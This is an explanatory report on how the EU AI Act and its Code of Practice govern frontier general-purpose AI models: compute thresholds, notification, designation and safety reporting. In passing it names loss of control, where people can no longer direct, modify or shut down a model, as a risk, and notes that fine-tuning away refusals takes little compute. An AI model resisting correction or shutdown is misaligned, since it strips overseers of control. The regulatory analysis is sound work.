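# What the EU AI Office receives about the most advanced AI models, and what it does with it

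## The law, the AI Office and the models concerned

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes it as the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, and regulates them according to their use. A tool that ranks job applicants faces strict rules, while most other software faces few or none.

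A separate chapter covers the models underneath those products. Its rules apply to a model regardless of what anyone later builds with it, and the most demanding ones apply only to the few companies that develop the most capable models. Those companies must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that such a model exists or is on its way. Most of them have also promised, under a voluntary code, to send detailed reports on each model's risks and safeguards. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, receives these notifications and reports.

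The arrangement's value depends on whether the information could change decisions such as whether a company releases a model or the Commission steps in. That depends on which models the law covers, what their developers have to hand over, and when.

### General-purpose models and their providers

The Act's *Article 3*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu with the changes of 2026, sets three conditions for a general-purpose AI model. The model must display "significant generality", it must competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other developers must be able to build it into a variety of products. The large language model behind a chatbot is a clear example, since it can also summarise contracts or write software. The definition applies whether the company sells online access to the model or gives the model away. It excludes models used only for research, development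 or prototyping until they reach the market.

Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission uses proxies. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, cites the Act's recitals, the explanatory remarks that precede the articles of an EU law. Under the recitals, a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which roughly means predicting missing pieces of the data. The Commission's later guidelines instead use training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took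 more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. Article 2, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the latest amendments marked, covers providers outside the EU on the same terms as those inside it. An American or Chinese developer is therefore in scope once it offers its model in the EU. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, though the European Commission thinks the duties for systemic risk should apply to such companies only in clearly specified cases.

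"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. Much of the reporting takes place in the period before that. If a provider builds its model into its own product, releasing the product counts as releasing the model. Recital 97, in the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts some models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but the European Commission reads the exemption as not covering models with systemic risk. It is less clear how far the duties extend to in-house use of those models. The Act's definition of putting a system into service covers a company's own use "in the Union", so in-house use in the EU could trigger the duties. In-house use in California looks much harder to bring under the Act, and a developer may work with a new model internally for some time before any customer sees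 it.

### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, that is, through the many products that other companies build on the model. The European Commission gives as examples a model that lowers the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, and a loss of control over models that act autonomously.

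High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative and does not depend on any particular skill, so an unchanged model could in principle drop out of the category once newer models overtook it. The Commission accepts that the set of models will shift as the technology advances and as society adapts to it.

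A model enters the category under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* if it has high-impact capabilities, measured with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision, known as designation, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The criteria for designation include the model's number of users, its results in capability evaluations and its access to tools. The Commission has written that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents.

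Benchmarks can only be run on a working model, and people can dispute what the scores mean. So the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Under Recital 112 (also on artificialintelligenceact.eu), such a model is therefore presumed to carry systemic risk.

A single chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips would take just under twelve days. The 10^25 threshold is a hundred times the figure at which the European Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose. In March 2025 the Commission, citing the research organisation Epoch AI, put the cost of training at this scale at tens of millions of euros.

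The Act counts training compute, although the concern is about capabilities, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Recital 111, in the excerpt on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for thresholds that are strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. Compute also has a practical advantage over benchmarks, because developers have to allocate it before training begins. They can therefore know that a model will cross the threshold, and tell the Commission, before anyone can test the model. If early information is to influence a release, the Commission would need to receive it at this stage.

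The threshold of 10^25 FLOP becomes a less precise test of the legal standard as training budgets grow and methods improve, because the standard moves with the field and the number is fixed. A model just above the threshold may by now be well behind the frontier, while an efficiently trained model below it may be more capable than the models legislators had in mind when they chose the figure. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and the Commission lists this one as under review. As long as it remains in force, a model below it can enter the category only through its measured capabilities or through designation.

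### The duties in Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, escape the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, Article 55(1) adds four duties:

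- evaluate the model;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development;
- keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them;
- secure the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats.

Of these four duties, only the one on incidents requires a provider to send the authorities anything unprompted. A provider could evaluate its model carefully, judge the risks tolerable and keep the results to itself, and under these duties the AI Office would learn of the results only by asking. This is the main gap that the voluntary code fills.

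The European Commission interprets several of the rules for general-purpose models, including those on notification and systemic risk assessment, as applying during development, although the Act generally exempts research and development until something reaches the market. The Commission also says that the AI Office expects discussions with providers to start early in development.

### The AI Office

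The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency. Any reference to the Office in the Act is legally a reference to the Commission. In practice, the Office's staff read the reports and question the companies, while the Commission makes formal decisions, such as designations and fines.

The Commission is also the only supervisor of general-purpose models, so a national regulator cannot open a parallel case under these rules. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, restates this exclusive competence. National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, but the AI Office oversees some of them, so its work is not limited to frontier models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these are systems whose maker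 belongs to the same company group as the developer of the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published a few days before the enforcement powers began, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. That figure covers only one unit, but evaluating models is the work for which technical expertise is hardest to find. The Omnibus now entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the clause creates no posts by itself.

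### What the Code adds to the law

Article 55 is short, and phrases like "assess and mitigate" leave companies much to interpret. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and around 1,000 stakeholders took part. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for providers of all general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

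That last chapter is the source of the two most informative documents the AI Office receives. The Safety and Security Framework is a company-wide account of how a provider assesses and limits systemic risk. The Safety and Security Model Report applies the framework to a single model and sets out that model's risks and safeguards.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance in another way. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance, and most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

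The European Parliament and Council made clear in the Omnibus that the Code does not give its signatories a "presumption of conformity". In EU product law, companies that follow an official harmonised standard usually get this presumption, which means authorities treat their products as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's option of approving a code by implementing act, which would have given the code "general validity" across the EU. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and must regularly check whether it is achieving its objectives.

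Providers still have reasons to sign the Code. The AI Office may take a provider's adherence to it into account when monitoring compliance, and the Commission may count commitments under the Code in a provider's favour when setting a fine. The Commission expects providers that do not sign to have adequate, effective and proportionate measures of their own, which may include reporting to the AI Office.

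A provider that fails to notify breaks the law, whereas a signatory that fails to send a Model Report breaks a commitment under the Code. Because the Code has only limited legal effect, the Commission would presumably have to establish a breach of the Act itself before it could fine the signatory. A missing report would be a good reason to look for such a breach.

### When the rules apply

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. Until then, the Commission could not compel providers to answer questions, give access to a model or pay a fine. The AI Office relied on technical compliance dialogues, which are informal exchanges in which it questions providers about their practices. The Commission still describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice".

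Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company can therefore have to meet all the duties for its newest model while it still has time to bring an older one, also on sale, into compliance.

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, left these dates unchanged. It amended neither Article 113(b), which started the general-purpose duties in August 2025, nor Article 111(3), which gives older models until August 2027. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement of the rules for high-risk AI systems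 as its most consequential change. Those rules are a different part of the Act and now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### The channels of information

The AI Office can receive information about a model with systemic risk in five ways. The timings below for the Framework and the Model Report come from the overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Channel | Law or Code? | What sets it off |
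|---|---|---|
| Notification | Law (Article 52) | The model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or the provider learns that it will; due within two weeks |
| Framework | Code | The notification; the signatory confirms its Framework within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before release, then gives the AI Office access within five business days |
| Model Report | Code | Placing the model on the market; due before release, with updates as the risks change |
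| Incident report | Law (Article 55); the Code adds deadlines | A serious incident |
| Documents on request | Law (Articles 53 and 91); the Code adds a standard form | A request from the AI Office |

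## Notifying the Commission that a model meets the threshold

A notification is usually the first thing the AI Office receives about a new model. It is short, and normally contains only the model's training compute and an explanation of how the provider arrived at that figure. It is useful mainly because it can arrive before training has started.

### The trigger and the two-week limit

Article 51 determines which models carry systemic risk, and Article 52 sets out the procedure. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires notification when a model has high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a). The provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets this condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". A provider that had already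 finished its calculations would therefore have trouble justifying a two-week wait.

It is easier to date when a model's training compute passes a threshold than when the model acquires high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list only two events that currently trigger a notification. Either the model's training compute passes (or will pass) 10^25 FLOP, or a company modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities and uses enough compute to become the provider of the modified model. The Commission could add other triggers, such as benchmark scores, through a delegated act, which is an amendment that it adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act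 authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

This reading leaves a gap, because the Commission also holds that a model belongs to the systemic-risk category, with all the duties that follow, as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. A developer that reached those capabilities with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore have a model with systemic risk but, on the Commission's reading, no duty to tell anyone. The AI Office would have to find the model on its own. A cautious developer might notify anyway, because the Commission's plain-language summary of Article 52, which has no legal force, mentions both the compute threshold and high-impact capabilities as triggers for notification.

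### When a provider knows that a model will pass the threshold

The duty to notify can begin at the planning stage, because it applies once "it becomes known that [the threshold] will be met". Recital 112 justifies this on the grounds that developers allocate compute in advance.

The European Commission says that, before the large pre-training run starts, the provider should estimate all the compute it will use on the model. (This is the main training run, in which the model acquires its general capabilities from a very large amount of data. Smaller experimental runs may come before it.) If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify. If it is below, the provider should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use for as long as the model exists, and notify if the total passes the threshold or is going to. The provider has to notify once it can reasonably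 foresee that the model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold, even if it is not certain.

It is less clear when a plan counts as knowledge that a model will meet the threshold. A company may reserve chips a year ahead and then change the size of the training run several times. The guidelines set the start of the run as the deadline for the estimate but set no earliest date, so a company that makes its estimate late can also notify late. A developer might also claim that it has not yet decided whether to offer the model in the EU. The European Commission describes the duties during development as covering models "intended for" the market, which seems to leave some room for that argument, at least until the developer's own plans contradict it.

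The first deadline under these rules was 16 August 2025. The European Commission expected a notification by then from any provider that, on 2 August 2025, had trained, was training or was planning to train a model with systemic risk for later release. The Commission could not yet fine providers that missed the deadline.

### What a notification contains

Article 52 requires "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". For the compute threshold, the European Commission asks for two things in particular:

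- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25);
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information.

The guidelines do not call for benchmark results, a planned release date or an account of the model's safeguards. From the notification alone, the AI Office can tell which company is training a model and how large the model is, but not whether it will be good at writing malicious software or whether the company has thought about that risk.

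One notification also covers later work on the model. The European Commission treats everything the same provider does to a model after pre-training starts, including work done after release, as part of that model's life. An upgrade that made a notified model much better at finding software vulnerabilities would therefore not seem to require a new notification. The AI Office would have to learn about it another way, such as from an updated Model Report.

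### Which compute counts

The threshold applies to cumulative compute. Under Recital 111, this includes compute used for any activity intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Training methods change too quickly for a complete list, so the European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission also explains how the rule applies in a number of cases.

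| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes, including data that the provider later discards |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the provider merges into the new model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
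| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) that are purely diagnostic | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model from which the new model learns by distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training | No |
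| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No |

Developers often generate far more text than they keep, so the rule on discarded data can add substantially to the compute that counts. If a provider has a model write 100 solutions to a problem and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the provider needed all of them to find the ten.

The exclusion of parent models probably has larger consequences. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, the parent, and the smaller model can acquire a good part of the parent's ability with a fraction of the compute. The developer counts the compute used to generate private training text with the parent, but not the compute used to train the parent itself. A practical argument for the exclusion is that a developer may distil from someone else's model without knowing how much compute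 went into it. However, a model's official compute figure can then understate the compute needed to produce its capabilities.

### Two ways of estimating it

Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they should document their assumptions. The European Commission describes two methods.

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

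C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the theoretical peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. U has a large effect on the result because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

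The architecture-based method starts from the model. The provider multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each pass. For large language models that use all their parameters for every piece of text, there is a convenient approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers split training text. The formula multiplies by six because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula would overstate their compute if the provider used the total number of parameters.

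Under both methods, every operation counts equally regardless of its numerical precision, so a provider cannot lower its total by switching to less precise arithmetic, which modern chips perform faster.

### An invented training run

Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters, which it will train on 15 trillion tokens. The architecture-based method gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

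That is 3.6 times the threshold. Even with a 30% error either way, the true figure would be between about 2.5 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25, so the company cannot reasonably doubt that it has to notify the Commission.

The company has 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and expects to achieve 40% of that peak. Together they perform 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, the whole run takes about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days, and the total passes 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days.

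If the duty began only when the total passed the threshold, the company could wait until day 32, halfway through the run, to notify the Commission. But when it approved the plan, say 60 days before training began, it already knew what the total would be.

| Days from the start of training | Event |
|---|---|
| −60 | The company commits the chips and estimates 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| −46 | Last day to notify the Commission |
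| 0 | Training starts |
| 18 | The running total passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 32 | The deadline, if the two weeks ran only from that moment |
| 65 | The pre-training run ends |

The AI Office would then know about the model at least 111 days before the end of pre-training, and longer before release, since fine-tuning and testing come after pre-training. Even a company that delayed its estimate until the day training started would have to notify by day 14, four days before the model passed the threshold.

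The result is less clear near the threshold. If the same company planned to use only 4 trillion tokens, its estimate would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would not have to notify at the outset. The true figure could be as high as 1.2 × 10^25 and the estimate would still be within the permitted error. Suppose the company later has the model write a trillion tokens of private practice material and throws most of it away. Generating text takes only the two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP and brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25. The company would have to notify within two weeks of knowing that it would do this. The Commission advises providers to keep monitoring because of cases like this, which are also the ones a provider could most easily miss.

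### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The European Commission does not want all of them to become providers, so a company becomes one only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as an indicator, in this case whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

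A third of the invented model's training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that used more than this to modify the model would become the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to send its own notification. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is a much lower limit in this case.

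The European Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. The criterion can also miss risky modifications. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take far less than a third of the original compute, but could change the model's risk more than extensive training in Portuguese would. Such a change might still count under the general test of a significant change in systemic risk, since the compute figure is only indicative. But the company that made the change would have little reason to report it.

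A company can also become a provider without modifying a model. If a developer outside the EU clearly rules out any use of its model on the EU market, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the European Commission treats the second company as the provider. That company would then be responsible for notifying the Commission about a training run it did not carry out.

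### Arguing that a model is an exception

A provider can argue in its notification that the model, although it meets the threshold, exceptionally presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics".

The most promising argument is that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The European Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would presumably have a better chance than one at 3.6 × 10^25. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

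Since the model may not exist yet, the evidence can include forecast benchmark scores, for example from a scaling analysis, which extrapolates from the results of smaller models. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capabilities, including:

- the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples;
- how the provider selects and processes its data, and how it trains the model;
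- the kinds of input and output that the model handles;
- the tools it will use and how much text it can take in at once.

A provider that accepts the classification sends in one number and the method used to calculate it, while a provider that contests it sends something close to a full technical description. At this stage, the AI Office may therefore learn the most about the models least likely to be dangerous.

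A provider could also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for this exception. A model that could help someone develop a pathogen is still classified as a model with systemic risk, even if its developer has trained it to refuse such requests. The safeguards count instead as part of the risk mitigation that Article 55 requires. This seems right, because otherwise a provider could merely claim that its safeguards work and avoid the duty to show it.

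The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments and gives reasons. Before rejecting them, it sends the provider a draft of the decision and allows it to respond and see the case file. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the Commission's answer. The provider's duties continue in the meantime, so submitting a weak argument does not delay them.

If the European Commission accepts the arguments, the systemic-risk duties stop applying to the provider from the moment it learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if it becomes known that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. This safeguard is important when the arguments rely on forecasts, because a model that the provider expected to be mediocre may prove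 more capable.

### Designation by the Commission

If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk as soon as it learns of the model. The provider also risks a fine. Not notifying does not delay the provider's duties, because the Commission treats them as having applied since the model first met the condition.

The Commission can also designate a model that never passed the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, these include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the compute used for training and the kinds of input and output, besides user numbers, evaluation results and access to tools. The Commission also mentions scalability. In its view, a model below the threshold can pose systemic risk through its reach or through scaffolding, which is software around a model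 that lets it plan, use tools and carry out a task in many steps. The Commission can amend the criteria by delegated act. When it designates a model on this basis, the provider's duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision.

Several of these criteria cannot be assessed during training, because a model has no users before its release and cannot be evaluated until it works. Designation under Annex XIII is therefore likely to come later than a notification would have, often after the model is on the market. Designation can bring a model under the rules, but it is unlikely to influence the original decision to release it.

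The scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. Article 52 lets the Commission designate a model after such an alert but does not oblige it to. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, so the panel's role is mainly to notice what the AI Office has missed. This could be useful for models below the threshold, since their developers have no duty to notify the Commission.

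If the Commission has designated a provider's model under Annex XIII, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Article 52 offers this procedure only for designations under Annex XIII. A provider that notified because of its model's compute can contest the classification when it notifies, but the article provides no procedure for doing so later. In principle, a model should leave the category once newer models overtake it, but it is unclear how its provider would get the Commission to confirm this.

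### The list that the Commission must publish

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure the publication of a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to keep it up to date, and to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first version of the list.

As of October 2026, no such list seems to be public, nor does any designation decision or count of the notifications received. The European Commission's page on the obligations of general-purpose AI providers gives an email address for notifications and refers to practical guidance, but it names no models. The Commission says it has been able to take decisions under Article 52, including designations, since 2 August 2025, so the late start of enforcement does not explain the lack of a list.

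Confidentiality can explain part of this. A notification may concern an unannounced model whose size and timing would interest competitors. Confidentiality seems a weaker reason for leaving out a model that anyone in the EU can already use, since the list need not include the compute figure. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell whether a provider failed to notify, successfully contested the classification or complied in full.

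### How well the threshold picks out the models that matter

Epoch AI, the research organisation whose cost estimate the Commission has used, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP. It lists another 22 that are probably below the threshold but that it could not confidently rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the number today is almost certainly higher. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an April 2026 article for the regulatory news service MLex, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

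We can't work out from these figures how many notifications the AI Office should have received. Many of the 33 models came out before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply, and some of the developers may not offer their models in the EU. The models on the list have become a mixed group. They range from Inflection-2, at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, to xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, which is 46 times the threshold, and they include a model from the oil company Aramco and three video generators. Legislators wanted the threshold to single out the most advanced models, but by 2025 it also covered many others.

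A more basic objection, from the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025), is that compute thresholds depart from the principle that law should be neutral between technologies, and may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Reasoning models, for example, owe part of their performance to compute used to work through a problem at length before answering, which does not count as training compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25 FLOP, given their size. The threshold can also miss distilled models and models that become much more capable with good scaffolding.

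The usual reply is that the threshold was only meant as an early filter that is easy to apply. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but unlike a benchmark score, it is available before there is a model to test. On this view, mistakes are tolerable because the Act lets providers contest the classification of models that do not belong in the category and lets the Commission designate models that the threshold has missed.

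The filter argument depends on both corrections working, and they do not work equally well. A provider whose model is in the category by mistake has a strong reason to say so and has the evidence. When the threshold misses a capable model, the developer has no reason to report it, so the AI Office has to find the model and build the case itself. The argument is therefore a convincing defence against the complaint that the threshold catches too many models, but a weaker one against the complaint that it misses some.

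The compute figure is also useful to the AI Office because outsiders often cannot work it out. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it gives no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it infers compute from benchmark scores, it is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A provider's own figure should be within 30% of the true value. With accurate figures, the Office can at least sort the notifications by compute and start with the largest models. It will probably have to do this, since its evaluation unit had only 36 staff this summer.

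After a notification, the AI Office can start a conversation with the company while the company can still change its plans, though compute alone would hardly justify asking it to delay a release. The European Commission encourages providers to cooperate informally with the AI Office during training, and signatories of the Code have four weeks from the notification to confirm a Framework. In the invented example, the Office would have more than three months to ask what the company intended to test for and what it would do if the results were bad.

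### The review of the threshold

The Commission has been under pressure to change the threshold since before the rules applied. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported in January 2025 that the French government wanted the threshold, along with the criteria and indicators for classifying models, updated by 2 August of that year. The Commission made no change by that date.

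Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), coordinated a pool of experts to give technical advice on how to categorise models. JRC (2025) lists six resulting reports, including one on training-compute thresholds.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by the summer of 2025 Germany had joined France in pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. People whose main concern is safety, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. But in April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

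The European Commission's notice that the threshold is under review gives no date or proposed figure. As of 27 July 2026, the official text of Article 51 on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk still set the threshold at 10^25. The Commission is required to amend it only "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, so the timing is largely up to the Commission.

Some in industry have asked for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. On Epoch AI's figures, that would have made the list much shorter, since only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26 among the models with a numerical estimate, and the figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. But in a separate projection, Epoch AI expects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A new fixed number would therefore soon have the same problem as the old one, unless the Commission raised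 it regularly or added a second criterion. The Commission has mentioned additional thresholds as a possibility.

If the threshold rose from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, providers would notify the Commission of the largest models just as early. The duty begins when a provider knows how big the run will be, and a company planning a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP knows at once that it will pass both thresholds. But the AI Office would lose its early notice of models between the two thresholds, including any that were unusually capable for their compute. The invented model, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is in that range. Its developer would no longer have to notify the Commission on the basis of compute, and the Commission would have to designate the model under Annex XIII to classify it as one with systemic risk.

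## What the Framework and the Model Report contain

Signatories of the Code use their company-wide Framework and the Model Report on the individual model to explain what the model can do, how they have tested it and what they would do about a bad result. A notification does not cover these points.

The *Code of Practice* (2025) lists the contents of the Framework in Measure 1.1 and those of the Model Report in Measures 7.1 to 7.5. The AI Office needs both documents, because a statement that a model is "below tier 2 for cyber risk" means little to a reader who doesn't know how the company defined tier 2.

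### Risk tiers and safeguards

A risk tier is a level of risk that a company defines mainly by what a model can do, such as carrying out a certain kind of cyberattack without help. The Code requires signatories to assess four risks for every model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
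- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

For each of these, the company must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. Otherwise, its models could already have passed the highest tier, and no later result would require the company to do more. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and may use other criteria for any of these that tiers do not suit.

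The Code lets each company decide where to set its tiers. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, gives an example in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer. In the example, a model reaches the cyber tier when it succeeds half the time at offensive challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing the model's parameters. To release it, the company must also check the identity of users who want advanced cyber capabilities, monitor for misuse, train the model to refuse harmful requests and filter its inputs and outputs.

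METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough for the tier. A real Framework could be vaguer, because the Code asks only for a "high-level" description of the safeguards. But the AI Office could hold the company to even a short description once a model reached the tier.

The Framework also lists trigger points, which are the points in a model's life when the company will run quick tests. A company can define them by time, training compute or the number of people with access, among other things. In the invented training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that tested its model after every 10^25 FLOP would do so on about days 18, 36 and 54. The AI Office would then know when the first evidence of a dangerous capability should appear, and could ask about it during training.

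### Forecasts of the next tier

A company has to prepare some safeguards before a model reaches a tier, so it needs to know roughly when that will happen. For each risk with tiers, the company must state in its Framework when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. This estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company has to justify it and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

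A Framework might give a 20% chance that a model will exceed the cyber tier by the end of March 2027, and a 60% chance by the end of September. The AI Office could then plan when it will need more cyber experts, and could ask in January whether the security the tier requires will be ready. A notification would not help with this, because it covers a single model and gives no date for any capability.

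Companies have some reason to forecast late dates for reaching a tier. A company that expects to reach one soon has to pay for safeguards and can expect more questions. Companies also risk little by being wrong, since the Code treats information about future developments as subject to change. However, after a year or two the AI Office can compare the forecasts with what happened, and a company whose models always reach tiers earlier than forecast will have trouble defending its next forecast.

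The Code also lets companies draw on forecasts and surveys produced with other providers. In March 2026, the AI Office and the companies that signed the Code discussed pooled forecasts in their taskforce on how to apply it. Pooling lets a company contribute an honest estimate without showing competitors its plans, and an average of several forecasts is often more accurate than a typical single one. But an average hides how early the leading company expects to reach a tier. If four companies expect to reach it in the middle of 2028 and a fifth in January 2027, the average is around March 2028, more than a year after the first model is expected. The companies would also have to define the tier in the same way, which the Code doesn't require.

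### Who decides, and on what grounds

The Framework must describe who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis, distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing the company's risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate.

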